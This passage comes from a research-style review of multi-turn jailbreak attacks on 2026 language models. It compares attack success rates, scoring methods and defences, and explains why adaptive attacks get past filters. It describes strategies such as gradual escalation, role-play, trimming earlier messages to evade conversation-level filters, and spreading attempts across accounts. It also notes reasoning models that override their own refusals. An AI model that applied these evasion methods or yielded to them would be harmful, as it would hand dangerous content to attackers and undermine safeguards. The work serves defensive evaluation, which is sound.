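This is evidence against the idea that a model becomes steadily more likely to comply as an attacker persists. It also doesn't fit a constant chance of success per message, since even a 1 in 12 chance would produce about seven successes in 88 rounds. The remaining goals may simply have been too hard for this attacker. The refusals in the history may also have made later refusals more likely, in which case starting new conversations would have worked better than continuing.

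The attack program was also poor at conversation. It had learned from single-turn examples, and in trial runs of more than about 15 turns it drifted from its goal and began thanking the target for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley therefore shortened the conversations to ten rounds and instructed the program not to copy the target's tone. A better multi-turn attacker might have made better use of the later rounds. With only 15 conversations, the 95% interval for the overall success rate runs from about 11% to 52%, and Owiredu-Ashley calls the study a pilot.

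The timing of the one second-round success is weak evidence that the conversation helped. The new framing may have worked because of the earlier turns, or it may just have been a better message. Sending it several times in new conversations would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the study ran each combination of goal and model only once.

### Removing the earlier messages

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how much of a successful attack conversation is needed for the attack to work again. They removed messages from the beginning and sent the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new conversation. The target model wrote new replies, and the judge scored the result.

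If the original attack reached a score of $v_j$ at message $j$, and the last $k$ messages alone reach $\tilde{v}_{j,k}$, the "effective horizon" is

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{k \in \{1, \dots, j\} : \tilde{v}_{j,k} \geq v_j - \epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for a lower score. Dividing by $j$ gives the share of the messages that was enough. A share of 1 means that the attack needed all of them.

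The measurements used two attack programs with conversations of up to five turns. One searched for a successful approach against Llama 3.3 70B, and the other had been trained to attack and ran against Llama 3.1 8B. In successful two-turn conversations, the average share of turns needed for the attack to work was 0.73 with the searching program and 0.68 with the trained one. The share for each of these conversations can only be 0.5 or 1, so the last message was enough by itself in about 54% of them with the searching program and 64% with the trained one.

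For longer conversations, the average share was about 0.5 to 0.6. The searching program had few five-turn successes in the first sample, so Wei and colleagues repeated that part with 1,500 goals instead of 200. The repeat produced 111 five-turn successes with an average share of 0.512, or about 2.6 messages out of five.

The results partly support both explanations. Many of the early messages were unnecessary as context, because the attack worked without them. But five-turn attacks still needed an average of 2.6 messages, so the last message alone often wasn't enough, and some shared history probably did help. The removed messages may also have been useful to the attacker through feedback rather than context. Wei and colleagues point out that the early turns may have helped the program discover what to ask later.

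The method may underestimate how much history an attack needs, because every shortened version is another attempt. Suppose each of the four shortened versions of a five-turn conversation had a 20% chance of reaching the original score. At least one would do so 59% of the time, and the conversation would appear to contain unnecessary messages. Wei and colleagues say repeating each replay would give a more robust estimate. These measurements targeted open-weight models, so the share could be different for a commercial model.

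### Rerunning one strategy

To study what makes extra conversations useful, Zhang and colleagues compared two attacks. The multi-agent attack used a new, planned strategy for each run, while gradual escalation kept the same strategy but generated its messages with more randomness. Both used the same methods for rewording failed messages and deciding when to restart. Gradual escalation reached a high success rate within a few runs, while the multi-agent attack improved more slowly and ended at about the same level.

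An attacker can therefore succeed with random variations on one good approach, without needing many different ideas. But the experiment doesn't test whether conversations work better than single messages, because every run was a full multi-turn conversation.

Their results also suggest that feedback matters. With the same budget and judges, gradual escalation and the multi-agent attack were the two strongest methods on all four targets. They are the only two of the five that base each message on the conversation so far, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be why they do better. The multi-agent attack also relied on extra attempts, since its success rate on GPT-5 fell by about 25 points with the smaller budget.

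The evidence that extra attempts help the attacker is stronger than the evidence that context does, because several studies changed the number of runs or messages and kept the attack the same. Context seems to help some attacks on some models, but a history of refusals may hurt the attacker. None of these studies measures the effect of context on a current commercial model while keeping the number of messages equal.

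### What this means for defence

If context weakens refusals, developers need to train models on long conversations, and safeguards need to assess the conversation as a whole. Li and colleagues at Scale AI note that refusal training often uses short, single-turn examples. Running a filter on the full history helps only if the filter is good enough to interpret it.

Gibbs and colleagues tested this with their coded attacks. They used a filtering toolkit called NeMo Guardrails and a simpler judge of their own, and ran each on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives the share of multi-turn attacks that got through:

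| Filter | Reads one message at a time | Reads the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | 45.5% | 62.2% |
| Their own judge with GPT-3.5 | 5.2% | 17.5% |
| Either filter with GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |

With the weaker model, access to the whole conversation made both filters worse. With GPT-4, nothing got through, but NeMo Guardrails also flagged 96.1% of completely harmless requests written in the same code. The paper's own judge flagged only 2.1% of those requests, but it flagged 35.7% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. A company that adds a conversation-level filter therefore has to measure the filter's false positives on ordinary conversations.

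Ending a conversation when a detector finds harm also has limits. CYGNET's chat interface does this, but the Scale AI testers used its API, which let them continue. They achieved 169 of the 240 goals before the detector triggered and another 17 afterwards, so ending the conversations would have prevented only those 17.

If extra attempts account for most of the success, judging each conversation more carefully isn't enough, because an attacker can start a new one with a clean history. The provider also has to limit how often each person can try, counting attempts across conversations. At a 5% chance per attempt, 100 independent attempts succeed at least once 99% of the time, compared with 40% for ten. But an attacker with five accounts and ten attempts on each still has a 92% chance, so the limit works only if the provider can link the accounts. The Scale AI testers faced no such limit, and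 the study suggests that future defences explore rate limits.

The result from Wei and colleagues is a reason to use both approaches. An attacker might need a long conversation with several refusals to find messages that work, then send only the last few in a new conversation. A safeguard that reads only the new conversation has no record of the search. One that links the two can treat the earlier refusals as evidence, although many ordinary users also rephrase a question after a mistaken refusal. A provider therefore needs to set the threshold using real traffic and consider what the user asked for as well as how many times they tried.

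## How do the commercial models of 2026 perform?

In May 2026, Cisco published single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates for 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Every model was vulnerable to some of the multi-turn attacks, with success rates ranging from 7.89% to 88.30%. Figures from other tests published in 2026 range from 1.4% to 97.14%, largely because the tests count different things.

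### Cisco's results

Conley and Chang sent 2,006 single-turn prompts to each of 15 models, or 30,090 in total. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations across all 15 models, and the attacker could adapt to the replies. The table covers ten of the models.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
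| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.64% | 16.20% | +12.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other five models had multi-turn rates between 12% and 14%. OpenAI's two smaller models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, had rates of 12.18% and 12.61%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 12.97%, Sonnet 4.6 had 13.36% and Haiku 4.5 had 13.53%.

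GPT-5.4 is much more resistant than Nova 2 Lite to single-turn attacks but less resistant to multi-turn ones. Cisco concludes that a single-turn success rate can't substitute for a multi-turn one, and its data clearly support that.

Cisco reports a ninefold increase in the attack success rate against GPT-5.4, from 2.74% in single-turn tests to 24.68% in multi-turn tests. Some of that increase may come from differences between the attacks, because the two tests used different sets and Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with high success rates in its collection. The data therefore don't show how much of the increase came from the multi-turn format.

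The choice of strategy made less difference than the choice of model. Averaged over the models, success rates ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Within each strategy, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was at least 79 percentage points. Gradual escalation's last place is a little surprising, since it was the strongest attack on GPT-4 in earlier tests. Developers may have trained their newer models against it because it is well known, or Cisco's version may be weaker than the published attack.

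Conley and Chang also report that success rates varied widely by subject, from 3.70% for bomb threats (54 attacks across all the models) to 61.33% for murder (75 attacks). Most subjects had only five attacks per model. The subjects also include branded content (48.00%) and attempts to extract a model's instructions (41.33%), so the overall rate mixes serious harms with what most companies would consider nuisances.

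In its summary, Cisco suggests that models with wider gaps between their two rates tend to come from companies that publicly emphasise capability over safety. OpenAI's results don't fit this very well, since GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate is twice that of GPT-5.4 Mini.

### How precise are the multi-turn rates?

The test had about 97 conversations and 466 attacks per model. Conley and Chang divide the successes by the number of attacks and calculate the margins of error as if every attack were independent. For GPT-5.4, that gives about ±3.9 points. But attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. If each conversation counted as only one independent trial, the margin would be about ±8.6 points. The right margin is probably between the two.

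Gemini 3 Pro clearly did worse than GPT-5.4, even with the wider margin. The order among the eight models with the lowest rates is much less certain. Nova 2 Lite leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 3.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance even if all the attacks were independent.

The definition of an "attack" is also unclear. Conley and Chang define it as an attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns, but a conversation contains several of them. An attack might be a single exchange or an attempt with one of the five strategies. The second reading would explain why most subjects had five attacks per model. If an attack is a single exchange, the share of conversations with a successful attack could be much higher than the published rate. GPT-5.4's 24.68% corresponds to about 115 successes in about 97 conversations, so anywhere from about a quarter of the conversations to all of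 them could contain a success, depending on how the successes were distributed.

Conley and Chang took the verdicts from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them, and they treat the reliability of the judging as outside the study's scope. This matters most for the lowest rates. If the judge recognised 90% of real successes on Nova 2 Lite and wrongly flagged 5% of failed attacks, a reported rate of 7.89% would mean a true rate of about 3.4%, and most of the recorded successes would actually be failed attacks.

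Cisco sells a product called AI Defense, which gives it a commercial interest in the results. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test with a judge whose errors are known, though it isn't evidence that the rates are wrong.

### Why did Amazon's models do better in conversations?

According to SC Media, the three Nova models were the only ones more vulnerable to single-turn attacks than to multi-turn ones. Conley and Chang report this but don't give a cause.

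The most likely explanation is probably that the tests used different material. In the single-turn test, hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest success rates. A model that readily swears or gives medical advice would do badly on such prompts, but might still refuse when a long conversation turns to murder. Amazon's models share a developer and perhaps much of their safety training, so all three could plausibly have the same weakness.

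The counting method could also contribute. If each exchange counts as an attack, harmless opening messages count as failed attacks and lower the multi-turn rate. This would affect every model, but it could push the multi-turn rate below the single-turn rate only if the single-turn rate was already high, as it was for all three Nova models.

A third possibility is that the Nova models are worse at following a complicated conversation. Gibbs and colleagues found something like this with GPT-3.5, which often failed to understand requests spread over several messages. A refusal early in the conversation may also have made later refusals more likely. Running the same goals in both formats would help separate these explanations.

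Nova 2 Lite was the only Nova model that resisted multi-turn attacks well. Nova Micro and Nova Lite had higher multi-turn jailbreak success rates than any OpenAI or Anthropic model in the test.

### Grok with reasoning on

Grok 4.1 Fast can run with or without reasoning, the intermediate steps a model generates before its answer. Turning reasoning on reduced its multi-turn jailbreak success rate from 88.30% to 43.47% and its single-turn rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. Even if each conversation counts as only one independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the 44.83-point multi-turn drop runs from about 33 to 57 points, so this is one of the more reliable results in the study.

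Reasoning may help because the model can infer where a conversation is heading before it replies. But Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal, and the two configurations may differ in other ways. Even with reasoning on, Grok had the third-highest multi-turn rate in the table.

Reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model safer. Financial Express describes research by Mao and colleagues on "Self-Jailbreak", in which a reasoning model identifies a request as harmful, then overrides that judgement in later steps. For companies that use Grok, a jailbreak success rate measured with reasoning on doesn't apply with reasoning off, or vice versa. Turning reasoning off to save time or money may make the system much less resistant.

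### What the 97.14% figure counts

The highest reported success rate comes from *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*. The researchers used four reasoning models as attackers and nine model configurations as targets, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles. They wrote 70 harmful requests, and each attacker pursued each request against each target in a ten-turn conversation, for a total of 2,520 conversations.

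Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 meaning harmful instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. A request counted as a success if any reply in any of its 36 conversations scored 5. This happened for 68 of the 70 requests (97.14%).

The 97% figure is therefore the share of goals achieved at least once in 36 conversations spread over nine targets. It is not the share of conversations that succeeded, or an attacker's chance of success against a chosen model. Financial Express rightly warned readers against treating it as a universal success rate.

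The rates for individual targets are more useful. They give the share of the 70 requests for which at least one of the four attackers got a reply with the top score:

| Target | Requests with a top-scoring reply |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |

One of the most alarming figures in the press comes from a study in which Claude 4 Sonnet resisted almost every request. It gave a top-scoring reply to only two of 70 requests, or about 3% (95% interval about 1% to 10%).

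The experiment that produced the 97.14% figure gives far lower rates when individual replies are counted. Among all the targets' replies, 7.89% reached the top score for cybercrime, the subject with the highest rate, and 2.31% did for drugs, the subject with the lowest.

The strict threshold, by contrast, lowers the measured success rate. A reply that broke the rules without giving complete instructions might score 3 or 4 and not count as a success, though another study could count it. The three judges agreed only moderately on exact scores (average kappa 0.52), but their average scores were close to those the researchers gave a sample of 100 replies.

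Hagendorff and colleagues also sent the requests directly to the targets, and the highest share of top scores was 4.28%, for DeepSeek-V3. The attack as a whole therefore works, but the comparison doesn't separate out how much of the gain came from context, because a direct request is one plain attempt and the attackers had up to ten messages in each of four conversations per target.

In another control, Hagendorff and colleagues replaced the reasoning attackers with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before replying. Only four of 900 replies reached the top score. The researchers conclude that reasoning is essential for a successful attacker. That is plausible, but Qwen3 235B is also a reasoning model and reached the top score on only 12.86% of requests. It often failed because it revealed its plan to the target. The attackers also weren't fully independent. Their instructions suggested persuasive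 strategies and ways to handle refusals, and the attackers didn't appear to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target.

In an encouraging test of a defence, the researchers added a fixed safety instruction to every message that the target received, and only five of 900 attack messages from DeepSeek-R1 led to a top score. The test used ten requests, and the researchers do not establish how much the instruction would reduce a model's helpfulness.

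The paper appeared in February 2026 but tested older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Its jailbreak success rates are a baseline for that generation and provide little evidence about the models companies were choosing between by the end of the year.

### The cost of a reliable jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, launched a leaderboard that measures models' resistance by estimating how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak" (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A universal jailbreak is an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

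FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks down into their building blocks and wrote a program to recombine them. It then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models:

- Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model and estimates that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro broke for under $300.
- Grok 4.5 broke for $58 across every domain, and for $24 in the cyber domain alone.

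A simple model shows how a price can come out of such a test. If testing one candidate attack costs $c$ and a share $q$ of candidates turn out to be universal, an attacker who tries them at random can expect to pay

$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{c}{q}.$$

If each candidate cost 50 cents and one in 100 were universal, the price would be $50. If 3,000 candidates all failed, $q$ could still be as high as about one in 1,000, so the tester could only say that the price was probably above $500. (These numbers are invented, and FAR.AI's own calculation may be more elaborate.) A result of "more than $14,000" is likewise a lower bound set by the amount of testing, and the real price could be slightly or far higher.

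Unlike a success rate, the measure includes the attacker's effort, which is a big advantage. An attack that works on most requests is also more dangerous than an occasional lucky reply, because the attacker can reuse it. But the threshold hides some failures. A model whose worst attack succeeded on 70% of the requests in a domain would count as unbroken.

The prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort and uses FAR.AI's program. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also kept some attacks out of the test and warns that the lack of a universal jailbreak doesn't certify a model as secure. The announcement doesn't specify whether any attacks ran over several turns, so the leaderboard can't be used to check Cisco's multi-turn rates.

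### Newer models

The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, the company behind the CYGNET defence. The tracker measures how well safeguards hold against single-turn and multi-turn attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Its headline figure is the chance that one attempt jailbreaks a model, with both formats combined.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
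|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These low rates are for a single attempt. At a 1.4% success rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts at each goal could achieve up to about 76% of the goals. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found weaker chemical and biological safeguards under sustained pressure. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them.

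Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026 also shows the effect of persistence. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 jailbreaks, a rate of 2.8% per message, but 1,179 of the participants (26%) succeeded at least once. The per-message rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index with *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public tests with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, including child abuse, weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking. The company plans to include more sophisticated attacks in later versions.

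The index score combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, so it isn't an attack success rate. If the score counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first. If refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 89. A model with 95% on both would score 95 and rank higher, although it complied with five times as many harmful requests. A company that wants a useful assistant may prefer that ranking, but it shouldn't treat the score as a measure of resistance to attack.

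Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models without safety filters. This fairly represents what an attacker can access, but it doesn't show how an open-weight model would perform at a company that had added filters.

### A government test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would provide information that could help someone plan an attack on the public or the electricity grid. All four chatbots initially declined some requests but complied within 12 hours of testing, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The investigators' methods included role-play, disguised requests and gradual escalation, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A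 Weak First Lock* (2026).

The GAO's result of four out of four can't be generalised as a success rate. The GAO gave each chatbot only one of two scenarios, so the results don't allow a comparison between them, and it concealed which chatbot produced which plan. The test does add evidence about finished consumer products, because their filters and account monitoring didn't stop a patient team in time. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

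In response, OpenAI sent the requests behind 325 of the replies to GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. The GAO didn't independently verify this. The method also favours Astra, because the requests came from conversations with older models. If Astra refused a request, an investigator would change the next message, but replaying fixed requests doesn't allow for that.

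### Why the rankings differ

The broad ranking of companies is more consistent across the tests than the numbers are. Google's and xAI's models did worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's in both Cisco's and FAR.AI's tests, and Claude 4 Sonnet was the most resistant target in the *Nature Communications* study. The results differ mainly on individual models and the size of the gaps.

This is partly because the studies tested different models. Cisco's test included none of the four models FAR.AI tested, and models from the same company can differ a lot, as OpenAI's results show. A ranking of companies based on one model from each could easily change with the next release.

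The figures also have different units and cover different harms:

| Source | What the figure measures | Main harms covered |
|---|---|---|
| Conley and Chang | Share of attacks that succeed, with several attacks per conversation | Mixed, from murder to branded content |
| Hagendorff and colleagues | Share of requests that succeed at least once in 36 conversations | Detailed instructions for crime and violence |
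| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Cost of finding an attack that works on most requests in a domain | Weapons of mass destruction, explosives and cyberattacks |
| Gray Swan | Chance of success in one attempt | Chemical and biological weapons |
| Artificial Analysis | Refusals of harmful requests combined with answers to harmless ones | Harms that are almost universally condemned |

The choice of harms alone can change how models rank. Developers often put their strongest filters on chemical and biological weapons, so a model may do well in Gray Swan's test and still produce hate speech or reveal its instructions in Cisco's. The tests also cover different safeguards. FAR.AI set out to measure everything a developer builds around a model, whereas Conley and Chang describe their results as base-model behaviour.

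Testers also disagree about which replies in a conversation should count. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), which presents a new multi-turn attack, scores only the last turn. It argues that counting a success at any turn gives one attack many chances, so the result should be compared with ASR@N rather than ASR@1. A ten-turn attack scored that way should be called stronger than a single-turn attack only if it beats ten attempts of the single-turn attack. This rule makes sense for comparing attacks, but a company that wants to know whether a model produced harmful material has to count the earlier turns too.

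A model that sometimes complies with a harmful request but later recovers looks safe under last-turn scoring, but any-turn scoring makes it look as bad as one that never recovers. Two testers could therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders even if they ran identical conversations.

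## Are commercial models becoming harder to jailbreak, or does the weakness persist?

The best-defended commercial models have become much harder to jailbreak, but nobody has yet shown one that a determined expert can't break. People disagree mostly about which matters more. OpenAI emphasises the improvement when it releases a model, while Cisco and researchers who keep breaking published defences emphasise the remaining weakness.

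Some people think models are becoming harder to jailbreak but remain vulnerable. Davies (2025), who heads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the progress real in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, but says that his team has jailbroken every model it tried and that the field is a long way from solving the problem. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, doubted until recently that effective defences against serious misuse were possible, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 podcast interview from The Cognitive Revolution.

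### The same attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-5

Running the same attacks on an older and a newer model gives the clearest evidence of improvement. Zhang and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o (released May 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025). The table shows the share of HarmBench goals for which all three judges recorded a success. Every attack had ten exchanges with the target in the first pair of columns. In the second pair, each attack used the settings from its original paper and had up to 50 exchanges.

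| Attack | GPT-4o, 10 exchanges | GPT-5, 10 exchanges | GPT-4o, up to 50 | GPT-5, up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | 67.3% | 18.3% | 64.8% | 19.0% |
| Multi-agent | 59.8% | 25.2% | 72.6% | 37.7% |
| Planned chain | 44.7% | 11.3% | 49.1% | 20.8% |
| Actor-based | 19.5% | 10.7% | 43.4% | 25.8% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 17.6% | 7.6% | 17.6% | 12.0% |

With ten exchanges, gradual escalation's success rate fell by 49 points (95% interval about 40 to 58) and the multi-agent attack's by about 35. All five attacks succeeded less often on GPT-5 with either budget, although foot-in-the-door's drop with the larger budget could be due to chance. The judges may have made different mistakes on the two models, but only a very large difference could produce a 49-point drop.

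Allowing more exchanges raised the multi-agent attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 25.2% to 37.7% and more than doubled the actor-based attack's rate. For all five attacks, the success rate on GPT-5 was a larger fraction of the rate on GPT-4o when the attacker had more exchanges, so the newer model's relative advantage was smaller against more persistent attackers.

A sceptic can object that most of these attacks were public before GPT-5 came out, so OpenAI may have trained the model against them. Zhang and colleagues provide a partial answer. They combined parts of gradual escalation and the multi-agent attack into a new attack, which achieved 84.3% of the goals on GPT-4o and 38.7% on GPT-5 with the five-point judge alone. OpenAI couldn't have trained GPT-5 on a combination that didn't exist yet, so its advantage extends at least to a new arrangement of familiar parts. On the other hand,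 the new attack did better on GPT-5 than either of its sources, which reached 25.2% and 32.7% in the same test. (The gain over the second could be chance.)

The comparison doesn't show what improved. GPT-5 ran with reasoning turned on, a feature GPT-4o lacks, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the rates for closed models may include the effect of the developer's filters.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

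AISI instead measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, which here means one that works across a range of harmful requests. AISI is a government body that has studied more than 30 frontier systems, often with the companies that make them.

In May 2024, the UK's AISI tried basic attacks on four models and got harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when it repeated each attack five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two later systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, an expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known attack. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new attack.

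This is a large difference, but it comes from one pair of systems, which AISI doesn't name and which may come from different companies. The ten minutes also exclude the time it took to discover the public attack, so the ratio partly compares reusing an attack with inventing one. The ratio may also understate the difference, because the testers had more experience when they reached the second system and should have been faster. Davies calls expert time a rough measure and says his team is working on better ones.

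Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended subjects. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. The developer's safety report and jailbreak posts on social media can therefore give opposite impressions of the same model, and both can be accurate.

The latest measurements concern cyberattacks, so they don't extend the earlier series on biological misuse. In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports universal cyber jailbreaks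 in every round of AISI's pre-launch testing, some of them developed within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks AISI reported. As of November 23, 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer time for developing a biological misuse jailbreak, so it isn't publicly known whether the 40-fold increase has continued.

### What developers report

The most recent developer figures are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request a model didn't refuse counted as a successful attack, the success rate would have fallen from 41% to 8.5%.

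How much this means depends on where the attacks came from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks written by attacker models whose task was to beat earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that those earlier models are therefore expected to score lower. Suppose two equally resistant models each fail on a random 10% of hostile prompts. A tester who keeps only the prompts that beat the first model will measure a 100% attack success rate against the first and 10% against the second. OpenAI reduces a related problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it didn't use in training, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

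OpenAI's multi-turn test is more informative. The attackers adapt to the model's replies, and OpenAI kept them out of Astra's training. The model gets credit only if it withstands all $n$ attempts, so the score is the complement of ASR@$n$. Astra did better than earlier models, and OpenAI considers this promising evidence that its training generalises to unfamiliar attackers. The test excludes the filters that OpenAI runs around the model. OpenAI also wrote the attacks, chose the judge and sells the model, so an independent version of this test would be much more convincing.

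Filters have probably done as much as training to make models harder to jailbreak. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. It also used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, have a far better record than any chat model had in 2023. People attacked them for more than 3,700 hours and found only one fully successful attack, according to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*.

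### When the attacker adapts

In February 2026 the same AISI post announced an automated attack that got past those classifiers. It also got past the input filter that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Running it cost about $330 against Anthropic's system and $210 against OpenAI's. On biological questions that the attack hadn't been developed on, the replies from Anthropic's system went from an average score of 0% for harmful technical detail to 25.5%, and to 68% with some additional prompting. (These are scores for content, so they aren't attack success rates.)

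The $330 covers only the cost of running the attack. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The attack on Anthropic's system also required 660,000 queries. AISI notes that the accounts it used to attack OpenAI's system were exempt from enforcement, and that an ordinary customer would probably have been banned. Both companies have since added measures against the attack. That a specialist government team needed months is some reason for optimism, but a defence with an excellent record still failed once someone designed an attack specifically for it.

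Tests of published defences show the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using attacks adapted to each one. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against two defences that mark or repeat parts of the prompt, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human testers also found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

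*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks in that study had success rates above 90% across twelve defences. It also cites an earlier retest in which Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight prompt-injection defences they examined, with success rates above 50%.

Zhang and colleagues tested their combined multi-turn attack against three defences, one of which was designed to track risk across a conversation. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded between 80.4% and 86.2% of the time against these defences, compared with 84.3% in the main test without an added defence. On Llama 3 70B, the defences may have helped slightly, as its success rate was 79.1% to 84.1%, compared with 88.7% in the main test.

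These retests are strong evidence that a low success rate for fixed attacks doesn't predict resistance to an attacker who studies the defence. They are weaker evidence about commercial services. Most of the defences were academic proposals tested individually, while a large provider combines several and can ban accounts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that some of the attacks on the twelve defences used gradients, which are information about a model's internals that customers of a closed model don't have. Many of the tests also concerned prompt injection rather than jailbreaks.

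### Can any behaviour be ruled out?

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the weakness to persist. In its simplest form, the argument is that if each independent attempt has the same nonzero chance $p$ of success, ASR@$N$ approaches 100% as $N$ grows. Language models usually give every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so $p$ is rarely exactly zero. But the argument has no practical meaning if $p$ is $10^{-30}$, because nobody will ever see a success.

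Yotam Wolf and colleagues published a stronger version in 2023. They showed that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can make a rare behaviour likely, and a longer prompt can make it likelier. A simplified version treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one harmful, where the harmful source starts with a small weight $w$. Suppose the attacker can write sentences that are each $\lambda$ times as likely under the harmful source as under the well-behaved one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model continues from the harmful source after $n$ such sentences are

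$$\frac{w}{1-w}\,\lambda^{n}.$$

If $w$ is one in a million and $\lambda$ is 2, the odds are about even after 20 sentences, and the harmful source has about 99% of the weight after 27. If training made the harmful source a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only ten more sentences. This is the most worrying part of the argument, because it suggests training can make a behaviour rare much faster than it can make it hard to elicit.

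The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The harmful behaviour is still possible, so $w$ is above zero.
- The model behaves roughly like such a mixture.
- The attacker can keep finding sentences with the same effect, and the model accepts a long enough prompt.
- Nothing outside the model, such as a filter or an account ban, interrupts the attempt.

The third is doubtful in a real conversation, because the model's own replies become part of the text. A refusal is more likely under the well-behaved source, so it shifts the odds back toward that source. The theorem also proves only that a suitable prompt exists, and finding it could take five minutes or an impractically long time. The argument leaves out the filters that a deployed system has.

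A developer could try to make $w$ zero by never teaching the model the harmful material. AISI reports early evidence that removing certain sources from the training data can prevent a model from learning harmful capabilities while preserving useful ones, but it isn't yet clear how precise or effective this is. This approach also can't help much with requests such as persuasive misinformation, which draw on skills the model needs for ordinary work.

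So the argument supports the claim that retraining alone won't bring the success rate to zero for every possible prompt, but not the claim that jailbreaking will stay easy.

### Ten times the cost and the same final success rate

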